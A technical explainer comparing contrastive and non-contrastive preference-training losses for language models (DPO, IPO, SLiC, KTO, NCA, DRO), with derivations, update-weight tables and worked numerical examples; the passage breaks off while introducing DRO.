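# Contrastive and non-contrastive preference losses: what training on the difference between two responses changes

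## What are DPO, IPO and SLiC?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) are methods for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better. All three increase the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one. Researchers at Google and Stanford University proposed them in their present form in 2023 as simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which until then was the usual way to train a model on such judgements.

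The methods differ mainly in their loss function, the number that training lowers by adjusting the model's weights. Each loss is based on a difference between the two responses.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and the reference model

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers work with the log-probability of the response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.4. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities, whatever their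 quality.

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to raise the log-probability of good responses to a set of prompts. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model, against which developers measure later change. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses as the reference when they have it. Otherwise, they fine-tune a substitute on the better response of each pair.

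π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of a response is log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when training begins, positive for a response that has become more likely since then, and negative for one that has become less likely.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence extends this to the model as a whole. It is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained model:

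KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], with y drawn from π

This average is never negative, even though individual log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a better response, called the chosen response, and a worse one, called the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, so preference pairs are cheaper to collect than expert-written answers for fine-tuning.

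Turning comparisons into a training signal takes an assumption about where they come from. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single number, its reward r, and makes the probability that a person picks the first response over the second depend on the gap between the two rewards:

p(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

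When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities. The model also assumes that all responses fit on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

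Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on the Bradley-Terry model. After supervised fine-tuning, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities match the human labels. They then let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically PPO, to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last stage maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and because the language model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

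The procedure takes a lot of memory and time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *SLiC-HF* that PPO needs a reward network and a "value" network, each of which may be as large as the language model, and that sampling responses inside the training loop slows every step. SLiC, DPO and IPO do not use reinforcement learning, and they do not need a reward model if people have already labelled the pairs.

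### Where the responses come from, and how researchers judge the result

Offline data is a fixed set of responses that developers collect before preference training starts. Online data consists of responses that they sample from the current model at each training step and label immediately, usually with a reward model. In semi-online training, they periodically sample a new batch from the current model and train on it for a while. A response is on-policy if the current model generated it.

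Offline data can come from the model that is about to be trained. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of SLiC on 64,000 existing human judgements of summaries that several other models had written. For the other version, their own fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model sorted these into pairs. Both datasets were offline because the summaries didn't change during training. But the responses in the second were on-policy at the first step, and became less so as the model changed.

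The usual measure of quality is the win rate, the percentage of prompts for which a judge ranks the trained model's response above a competing one. The judge may be a person or a model, and the competing response may be human-written or a baseline model's output. Zhao and colleagues tested models on summarising Reddit posts, using a ranking model with 11 billion parameters to compare each model's summaries with human ones. Before preference training, their fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters had a win rate of 45%.

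The win rates are only as reliable as the judge, which agreed with human raters on 73% of held-out pairs. In some runs the judge had also ranked the training data, so a high win rate partly measured how well the model had learned to match the judge's rankings. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons with crowd workers. They also compared summaries of similar length, because preference training had raised the average length from about 24 words to 37 or more.

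Win rates take a lot of computation to track during training. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, instead track ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires no sampling and no judge, but it measures the model's probabilities for existing texts, which only indirectly reflect the quality of what the model writes.

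### The three losses in one notation

Let y⁺ be the chosen and y⁻ the rejected response. The margin m is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

m = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)]

At the start of training m is zero for every pair. For a single pair, the three losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(βm)
- IPO: (m − 1/(2τ))²
- SLiC, in its later form: max(0, δ − m)

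*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC apply standard binary classification losses to the margin. DPO corresponds to logistic regression, IPO to least squares, and SLiC to the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The shapes of these losses matter for stability, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, IPO's rises again once the margin passes its target, and SLiC's is flat once the margin reaches δ.

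SLiC came first, though only just. Zhao and colleagues submitted their paper on 17 May 2023, and DPO followed later the same month. An earlier version of SLiC had ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text. The new paper replaced that similarity with human preference, hence the suffix HF, for human feedback. Its loss differs from the one in the list above:

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − λ log P(y*|x)

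P is the probability under the model being trained, and the hinge uses log-probabilities directly, without a reference model. The second term, with weight λ, raises the likelihood of a fine-tuning target y*, which is either the human-written summary or the best-ranked of the model's own samples. This term is meant to keep the model near its fine-tuned state, like the KL penalty in RLHF, but it doesn't need a second copy of the weights in memory. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.

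Later papers often write SLiC with log-ratios and drop the likelihood term. Tang and colleagues do both, and state that they omit the likelihood term. Their hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm), reaches zero when the margin m reaches 1/β. A result for "SLiC" in a later comparison may therefore concern a rather different loss from the one Zhao and colleagues used.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the RLHF objective for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the β in the loss is the one that weights the KL penalty. The loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69). With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.47 at a margin of 5 and 0.007 at a margin of 50, but never reaches zero. They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

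*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, October 2023) introduced IPO to remove the dependence on the Bradley-Terry model. IPO's objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, but it replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the source of the data. The word "identity" in the name means that IPO uses this probability unchanged, whereas RLHF and DPO in effect maximise its log-odds, which have no upper limit. The coefficient τ weights the KL penalty, as β does in DPO.

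The target 1/(2τ) comes from counting every pair twice. The derivation gives the margin a target of 1/τ when the chosen response comes first and zero when the order is reversed, and the sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between those targets. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should be about 148 times as large as under the reference model. With τ = 1 it should be only 1.65 times as large. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses, and did not train a language model.

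A model can reach the target margin and still rank the pair wrongly. Suppose that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −120, perhaps because the chosen response is longer. IPO with τ = 0.1 reaches zero loss when the margin is 5, which leaves the rejected response ahead by 15. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ), a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. The original SLiC-HF hinge compares plain log-probabilities, so with δ = 1 its loss stays above zero until the chosen response is ahead by 1, which takes a shift of 21 relative to the reference model.

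The formula for IPO also differs between papers. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts a coefficient β inside the square and sets the target at 1/2, while Tang and colleagues set it at 1.

| Source | IPO loss as written | Margin at which the loss is zero |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* | (m − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) |
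| Azar and colleagues, 2024 conference version | τ(m − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) |
| *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | (βm − 1/2)² | 1/(2β) |
| Tang and colleagues | (βm − 1)² | 1/β |

The factor τ in front of the square changes the size of the updates but not the target. The choice between 1/2 and 1 does change the target, so a coefficient of 0.1 gives a target margin of 5 in the first three rows and 10 in the last. β in Tang and colleagues' version therefore equals 2τ. From here on, this report uses Azar and colleagues' convention, with the target at 1/(2τ).

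### Use in current training

DPO is the only one of the three that developers widely adopted. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert says SLiC didn't catch on because of "a combination of luck and effectiveness". *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on its models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes using an online form of DPO after supervised fine-tuning in the general-purpose models and after reinforcement learning in the reasoning models. Mistral reports that this brought the models significantly closer to human preferences than offline DPO did. The Allen Institute for AI runs DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes that step as "a stage of contrastive learning" that adds capabilities fine-tuning alone does not provide.

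## What makes a preference loss contrastive?

Researchers use the word "contrastive" for two properties of a preference loss. The first is a push-down term, which directly lowers the probability of the rejected response. The second is coupling, which means that the size of the update to each response depends on how likely the other one is. DPO, IPO and SLiC have both properties, and fine-tuning on good responses has neither. Losses such as KTO and NCA have a push-down term but no coupling, and only some researchers call them contrastive.

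### How papers use the word

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes methods such as DPO and IPO as "a contrastive version of SFT" because their losses increase log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), which means raising the first term and lowering the second. In this sense, a loss is contrastive if it includes a term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response y⁻. The non-contrastive alternative the paper considers is a loss whose updates are closer to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

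Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compare eight losses that all use the rejected response. They call DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO pairwise because they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. They call APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT pointwise because they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected response's score independently of that difference. The score is usually the log-ratio, but SimPO uses the log-probability per token, and ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. All eight losses would be contrastive in Tang and colleagues' usage.

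"Contrastive" can also refer to the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), distinguishes "offline contrastive methods" such as DPO and IPO from online reinforcement learning with PPO. But the IPO loss works with both offline and online data, and Tang and colleagues ran it on both. A claim that contrastive losses give better models can therefore be about the rejected response, the coupling or the source of the responses.

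Keeping the data out of it, the two properties of the loss give three classes:

- A chosen-only loss raises the chosen response and has no push-down term.
- A separate loss also lowers the rejected response, but the update to each response depends only on that response.
- A coupled loss raises one and lowers the other by amounts that depend on both.

### The two update weights

Almost all of these losses depend on the model only through two numbers, log π(y⁺|x) and log π(y⁻|x). By the chain rule, a training step then moves the model's parameters in the direction

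w⁺ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − w⁻ ∇log π(y⁻|x)

where w⁺ = −∂L/∂log π(y⁺|x) and w⁻ = ∂L/∂log π(y⁻|x), and L is the loss. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update weight w⁺ sets how hard the step pushes the chosen response up, and w⁻ how hard it pushes the rejected one down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out both weights for thirteen losses. The two directions come from the model and the data, so the choice of loss mainly affects the two weights.

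Let u⁺ and u⁻ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so that the margin m is u⁺ − u⁻. The reference model is frozen, so a log-ratio has the same gradient as the log-probability itself. The weights follow from differentiating each loss:

- Fine-tuning on the chosen response has the loss −log π(y⁺|x). Its derivative with respect to log π(y⁺|x) is −1, and the rejected response does not appear.
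- DPO's loss is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor β. The margin rises with u⁺ and falls with u⁻ at the same rate, so the two weights are equal.
- IPO's loss is (m − 1/(2τ))², with derivative 2m − 1/τ. Both weights are therefore 1/τ − 2m.
- SLiC's hinge, max(0, δ − m), has slope −1 below the target δ and slope 0 above it. The likelihood term in the original version adds λ to the weight on the chosen response.
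- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) works with single responses labelled good or bad. In the simplified form that Chen, Wu and colleagues use, the loss is λ⁺σ(−u⁺) + λ⁻σ(u⁻), where λ⁺ and λ⁻ set the importance of good and bad examples. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)σ(−z).
- DIL-BCE, a loss from 2025 derived from imitation learning, is −log σ(u⁺) − log σ(−u⁻). This is the binary cross-entropy of a classifier that labels each response good or bad.

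| Loss | Class | Weight on the chosen response, w⁺ | Weight on the rejected response, w⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen response | Chosen-only | 1 | 0 |
| KTO, simplified | Separate | λ⁺σ(u⁺)σ(−u⁺) | λ⁻σ(u⁻)σ(−u⁻) |
| DIL-BCE | Separate | σ(−u⁺) | σ(u⁻) |
| DPO | Coupled | βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) |
| IPO | Coupled | 1/τ − 2m | 1/τ − 2m |
| SLiC, later form | Coupled | 1 if m < δ, otherwise 0 | 1 if m < δ, otherwise 0 |
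| SLiC-HF, original form | Coupled | 1 + λ if m < δ, otherwise λ | 1 if m < δ, otherwise 0 |

In the last row, m is the difference in plain log-probabilities. IPO's weights become negative when the margin exceeds its target of 1/(2τ). Training then lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one until the margin returns to the target.

Two pairs that both have a margin of 4 illustrate the difference between separate and coupled losses. In pair A, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −2 and the rejected one −6, so both have become less likely since training began. In pair B, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −2.

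| Loss | Pair A: w⁺, w⁻ | Pair B: w⁺, w⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.040, 0.040 | 0.040, 0.040 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| KTO, simplified, λ⁺ = λ⁻ = 1 | 0.105, 0.002 | 0.105, 0.105 |
| DIL-BCE | 0.881, 0.002 | 0.119, 0.119 |

DPO and IPO give the two pairs identical weights because their losses depend only on the margin. In pair A, DIL-BCE pushes the chosen response up strongly and barely pushes the rejected one down. KTO also stops pushing the rejected response down, but it gives the chosen response the same weight in both pairs, because KTO's weight depends only on how far the log-ratio is from zero. The absolute sizes of the weights are not comparable between rows, because developers tune the learning rate for each loss and common optimisers rescale the gradient.

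Even with separate weights, the two probabilities may not move independently, because both updates change the same parameters. Lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of the other.

### Testing for coupling

A loss is coupled if w⁺ depends on the probability of the rejected response. For DPO, the derivative of w⁺ with respect to log π(y⁻|x) is β²σ(βm)σ(−βm). This is always positive, so DPO pushes the chosen response up harder when the rejected response is more likely. For a separate loss, this derivative is zero.

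Gorbatovski and colleagues use a related criterion, which is that the derivatives of a pairwise loss with respect to the two scores add up to zero. They do so because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. When the score is the log-ratio, this means that w⁺ and w⁻ are equal. But a coupled loss can have unequal weights. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response, so its two weights differ whenever the lengths do, although both depend on the same difference. Of the eight losses that Chen, Wu and colleagues class as "entangled", their word for coupled, only four have equal weights.

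A loss can also pass the equal-weights test without coupling the two responses. The loss −m, where m is the margin, gives both responses a weight of 1 at every margin, so neither weight depends on the other response. Coupling requires a loss that is nonlinear in the margin. SLiC's hinge is linear until the margin reaches its target δ, and its only coupling is that both weights drop to zero together at that point.

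The coupling can even be written as a term of its own. ASFT's preference loss is −log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the length-normalised probabilities of the two responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's preference loss is the same expression plus one more term:

log[p⁺(1 − p⁻) + p⁻(1 − p⁺)]

This is the only part that mixes the two responses. The same algebra turns DIL-BCE into DPO with β = 1 if σ(u⁺) and σ(u⁻) replace p⁺ and p⁻.

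If σ(u) is read as the model's probability that a response is good, DIL-BCE trains the model to label both responses correctly, while DPO trains it to pick out the good one given that exactly one is good. In pair A, the chosen response has only a 12% probability of being good, so DIL-BCE's loss is 2.13. The rejected response has a much lower probability, so DPO's loss with β = 1 is only 0.02. In pair B, DIL-BCE's loss falls to 0.25 and DPO's stays at 0.02.

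### Losses that are hard to classify

During training, the update from the original SLiC-HF loss changes when the margin reaches δ. Below δ, the loss pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. Above δ, only the likelihood term remains, and the update is the same as in chosen-only training with weight λ. The whole loss is still coupled, because the margin determines when the push-down term switches off. The weights in the table also apply only when the likelihood term's target is the chosen response. If the target is a separate human-written summary, as in some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the update includes a third gradient from that summary.

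KTO is less clearly separate than it appears in its simplified formula. The full loss includes β and subtracts a reference point from each log-ratio. This reference point is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. The training code computes it from the other examples in the batch and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient, so the weight on one response depends slightly on the rest of the batch. KTO still belongs with the separate losses, because it gives no special role to the rejected response to the same prompt and can be trained on unpaired responses. Fixing the reference point at zero gives APO-Zero, apart from constants.

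Cal-DPO is a stranger case, because Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise although it contains a DPO term. They write it as:

−log σ(m) + (u⁺ − 1/(2β))² + (u⁻ + 1/(2β))²

The two squares independently pull the chosen log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one towards −1/(2β). Differentiating gives w⁺ = σ(−m) + 1/β − 2u⁺ and w⁻ = σ(−m) + 1/β + 2u⁻. By the strict test the loss is coupled, since σ(−m) appears in both weights. With β = 0.1, however, each weight starts at 10.5 and the DPO term supplies only 0.5 of that, so it is fair to describe the loss's behaviour at that setting as pointwise. With β = 1, the DPO term would supply a third of the initial weight.

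In best-of-N training, developers sample several responses to a prompt, pick the best one with a reward model or another judge, and fine-tune on it. The comparison only selects the training example. The loss is −log π(y⁺|x), which gives every losing response zero weight, so the method is chosen-only. The losing responses may still become less likely because all probabilities must sum to one, but the loss has no term for them.

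### The link to contrastive representation learning

The word "contrastive" comes from the older field of contrastive representation learning. There, a network turns images, sentences or other inputs into vectors, and training brings the vectors of matching inputs closer together than those of mismatched ones. A typical task is to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of captions. The standard loss is InfoNCE, which turns the similarity scores of all candidates into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the right candidate a low probability.

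*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to responses. Given K responses to a prompt, one from the ideal model that RLHF aims for and the rest from the reference model, the task is to identify the one from the ideal model. The paper's InfoNCA loss converts the rewards of the K responses into target probabilities, converts β times their log-ratios into predicted probabilities, and takes the cross-entropy between the two. Each response's update is weighted by β × (target probability − predicted probability).

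At the start of training, the predictions for four responses are all 0.25. If the targets are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the weights are 0.35β, 0, −0.15β and −0.2β. The weights always sum to zero, so InfoNCA is coupled in the same way as DPO. With two responses and a temperature so low that the better one has a target of 1, InfoNCA is exactly the DPO loss.

NCA, from the same paper, builds on noise contrastive estimation, in which a classifier learns to tell real data from artificial noise one item at a time. The classifier in NCA sees a single response and predicts whether it came from the ideal model or the reference model. The "noise" in its name is the output of the reference model, and the contrast is between these two sources. For a preference pair, the loss is:

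−log σ(βu⁺) − ½ log σ(−βu⁺) − ½ log σ(−βu⁻)

NCA is a separate loss, despite having "contrastive" in its name, because no term contains both log-ratios. The weight on the chosen response is β[σ(−βu⁺) − ½σ(βu⁺)], and the weight on the rejected one is ½βσ(βu⁻). Both start at β/4. The chosen response's weight reaches zero when its log-ratio is (log 2)/β, or about 6.9 with β = 0.1, and is negative above that. NCA therefore pushes the chosen log-ratio toward that value, whereas DPO has no preferred value for either log-ratio. Chen, He and colleagues describe this as the difference between absolute and relative likelihood.

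Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, make the connection through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is hard to compute directly, so researchers maximise a lower bound on it. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is the average of a scoring function T over matched pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over pairs drawn independently. The derivation treats chosen responses as samples from a preferred model and rejected ones as samples from a dispreferred model, and replaces the second average with an equal mixture of the two. With one response of each kind, and leaving out constants, the quantity to maximise is:

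log[e^(T⁺) / (e^(T⁺) + e^(T⁻))] = log σ(T⁺ − T⁻)

The last step sets T to β times the log-ratio, which gives DPO. This step is less rigorous than the others because Lv and colleagues define T as the log of the trained model's probability divided by the preferred model's, while the DPO formula divides by the reference model's probability for both responses. The derivation therefore supports a close resemblance between the two objectives more than an exact match.

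Replacing the mutual-information bound with one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a loss called MIO, which has the same formula as pairwise NCA with β = 1. The original argument leads to a coupled loss and this small variation leads to a separate one, so we can't use the argument to decide which of the two is "contrastive".

The analogy with representation learning also has practical limits. An image model may compare each caption with thousands of others, while DPO usually has one rejected response per prompt. Lv and colleagues report that the estimate of mutual information cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of negative examples. With one negative, this ceiling is zero, or 0.69 if K also counts the positive example, as it usually does for InfoNCE. DPO can still rank two responses well, but it cannot be measuring much mutual information. Lv and colleagues also tested the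 two bounds on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with a single negative example. The Jensen-Shannon version gave steadier gradients but was not consistently more accurate, and a toy problem like this is weak evidence about how language models train.

The negative examples also differ. In representation learning, most are unrelated items from the same batch. In a preference loss, the negative example is the rejected response, which answers the same prompt as the chosen one, may share most of its wording, and is often only slightly worse.

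The largest difference is in how the model is used after training. An image-captioning search ranks candidates by their similarity scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A language model generates text from its probabilities. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, but the lost probability moves to unlabelled responses.

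## Why do these losses compare two responses instead of scoring each one?

In the RLHF objective, each response's ideal log-ratio depends on its reward and on a constant for the prompt called the partition function. Computing this constant for a language model would take far too much computation, but it cancels in the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt, which is why DPO and IPO compare responses. SLiC also compares responses, but because it was designed to rank a model's outputs. The drawback is that the comparison determines only the difference between the two log-ratios, not the value of each.

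### The ideal model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. The KL divergence is itself an average of log-ratios, so both parts fit into one average:

average of [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))], with y drawn from π

Now define a new model π* by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling:

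π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = sum over all y of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) is the partition function, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Replacing π₀(y|x) in the average with Z(x) π*(y|x) e^(−r(x,y)/β) turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) omits Z(x) from this step. The resulting DPO loss is still correct, but the expression for π* is then not a probability distribution.

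Taking the logarithm of π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β u*(y) + β log Z(x)

where u*(y) is the ideal log-ratio of response y. If developers knew Z(x), they could train on each response separately and move its log-ratio towards r/β − log Z(x). But Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 different responses of 200 tokens.

Sampling doesn't help much either, because Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over responses from the reference model, and rare responses with high rewards dominate this average. With β = 0.1, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its term in the average by about 22,000. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a usable estimate at this β would take about 10^40 samples if the rewards followed a standard normal distribution.

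### How the partition function cancels

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and disappears from the difference:

r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) = β [u*(y⁺) − u*(y⁻)]

The right-hand side is βm, where m is the ideal model's margin. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference in rewards, so the probability that a person prefers y⁺ is σ(βm). Rafailov and colleagues replace the ideal model with the model being trained and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss for each pair, −log σ(βm), where m is now the margin of the model being trained. Subtracting the rewards also removes any error that is the same for both responses.

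A similar calculation leads to IPO. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, start from a squared error on single responses, with an unknown constant for each prompt. For a given model, the best constant is the average of r − βu over the responses in the data. Estimating it from two responses leaves a squared error on the difference between them:

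(r₁ − r₂ − β(u₁ − u₂))²

Replacing the difference in rewards with a preference label gives the IPO loss. We can therefore think of a pairwise loss as a single-response loss that uses the second response to estimate the missing constant.

### The constant that the data leave free

The DPO, IPO and reference-based SLiC losses depend only on the margin between the two responses' log-ratios, so adding the same number c to both log-ratios does not change the loss. The original SLiC-HF loss also includes a likelihood term, weighted by λ. If that term's target is the chosen response, raising both log-probabilities by c lowers the loss by λc.

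Preference labels cannot distinguish between two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt. For rewards, this is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues call such functions equivalent and prove that they lead to the same preferences and the same ideal model.

A model's probabilities depend on the level of the log-ratios as well as the gaps between them. The probabilities must sum to one, so the log-ratios of all responses cannot rise together. If a dataset connected every possible response through comparisons, the gaps and this constraint would determine every probability. But a preference dataset usually has two responses per prompt, and the probabilities of both can rise or fall together while those of the unlabelled responses change to keep the total at one.

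### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1. The partition function is

Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2/e ≈ 1.733

and its logarithm is about 0.550. Subtracting this from each reward gives the ideal log-ratios.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Ideal log-ratio | Ideal probability |
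|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.784 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.550 | 0.173 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | −1.550 | 0.042 |

B is better than C, so it is the chosen response if a dataset contains only these two. But its probability should still fall from 0.3 to 0.173, because the ideal model moves probability to A. So a fall in the probability of a chosen response is not always an error.

The pair B and C does not contain enough information to find this solution. In the ideal model, the margin between them is 1, but many other models have the same margin:

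| Model | A | B | C | Margin of B over C | Average reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.300 |
| B becomes more likely | 0.496 | 0.405 | 0.099 | 1 | 0.349 |
| Ideal | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.550 |
| B and C nearly disappear | 0.981 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.375 |

Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer B to C 73% of the time, and DPO's average loss over their labels is lowest at a margin of 1. The last three models all reach this minimum. They also have zero loss under IPO with τ = 0.5 and under SLiC with δ = 1. Adding a comparison between A and B would determine all three probabilities, since only one set has both correct gaps and sums to one.

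In general, a response should become more likely only if its reward is above β log Z(x). This threshold is 0.55 in the example, while the reference model's average reward is 0.3, so even a better-than-average response may have to become less likely. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.93, close to the highest reward. The example is a favourable case because all the probability that B and C lose goes to the best response. In a real model, it may go to unlabelled responses that are worse than either.

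### Supplying the constant for single responses

A loss that scores a single response has to handle a constant that would cancel if it compared two responses. KTO, DRO, reward partitioning and QRPO each replace this constant in a different way, which determines what data they need.

| Method | Data for each prompt | Treatment of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, SLiC | Two ranked responses | Cancels |
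| KTO | One response labelled good or bad | A reference point shared by the whole batch |
| DRO | One or more scored responses | A second network learns it |
| Reward partitioning | Several scored responses | A sum over those responses estimates it |
| QRPO | One response, a reward function and samples from the reference model | An exact formula, after a change of reward |

Richemond and colleagues point out that the constant matters because the data are offline. If the responses come from the current model, the average of ∇log π(y|x) over them is zero, so subtracting any constant from the rewards for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. When the responses come from another source, this average is generally not zero, and a wrong constant pushes the model in the wrong direction.

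### KTO and its reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their method on prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For a response with log-ratio u, the loss is

- λ⁺[1 − σ(β(u − z₀))] if the response is good
- λ⁻[1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))] if it is bad

where z₀ is the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO measures the chosen response against one rejected response, whereas KTO measures each response against the average log-ratio of everything the model might write.

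In theory, this also cancels the partition function. At the ideal model, βu* is the reward minus β log Z(x), and βz₀ is the average reward minus the same constant, so their difference is the response's reward minus the ideal model's average reward. In the example, z₀ is 0.192 and the average reward is 0.742, so B is 0.742 below the reference point.

In practice, KTO estimates z₀ from a batch, which assumes the same partition function for every prompt in the batch, as Richemond and colleagues point out. The reference point also affects only the size of an update. The good or bad label decides its direction, even when the RLHF objective would move the response the other way. For example, if developers split the pair B and C into a good example (B) and a bad one (C), KTO raises the probability of B, although the ideal model would lower it.

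Ethayarajh and colleagues reported in 2024 that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters when they split each preference pair into two separate examples. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. An even simpler method, offline PPO with a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, did as well as DPO on every model they tested except Llama-30B. But in that comparison, preference training barely improved on fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so equal results at those sizes are weak evidence that pairs are unnecessary.

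### DRO and the learned constant

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, trains a second network to predict V(x) = β log Z(x) while the language model learns from the scores. For one response with reward r, the loss is

½(r − V(x) − βu)²

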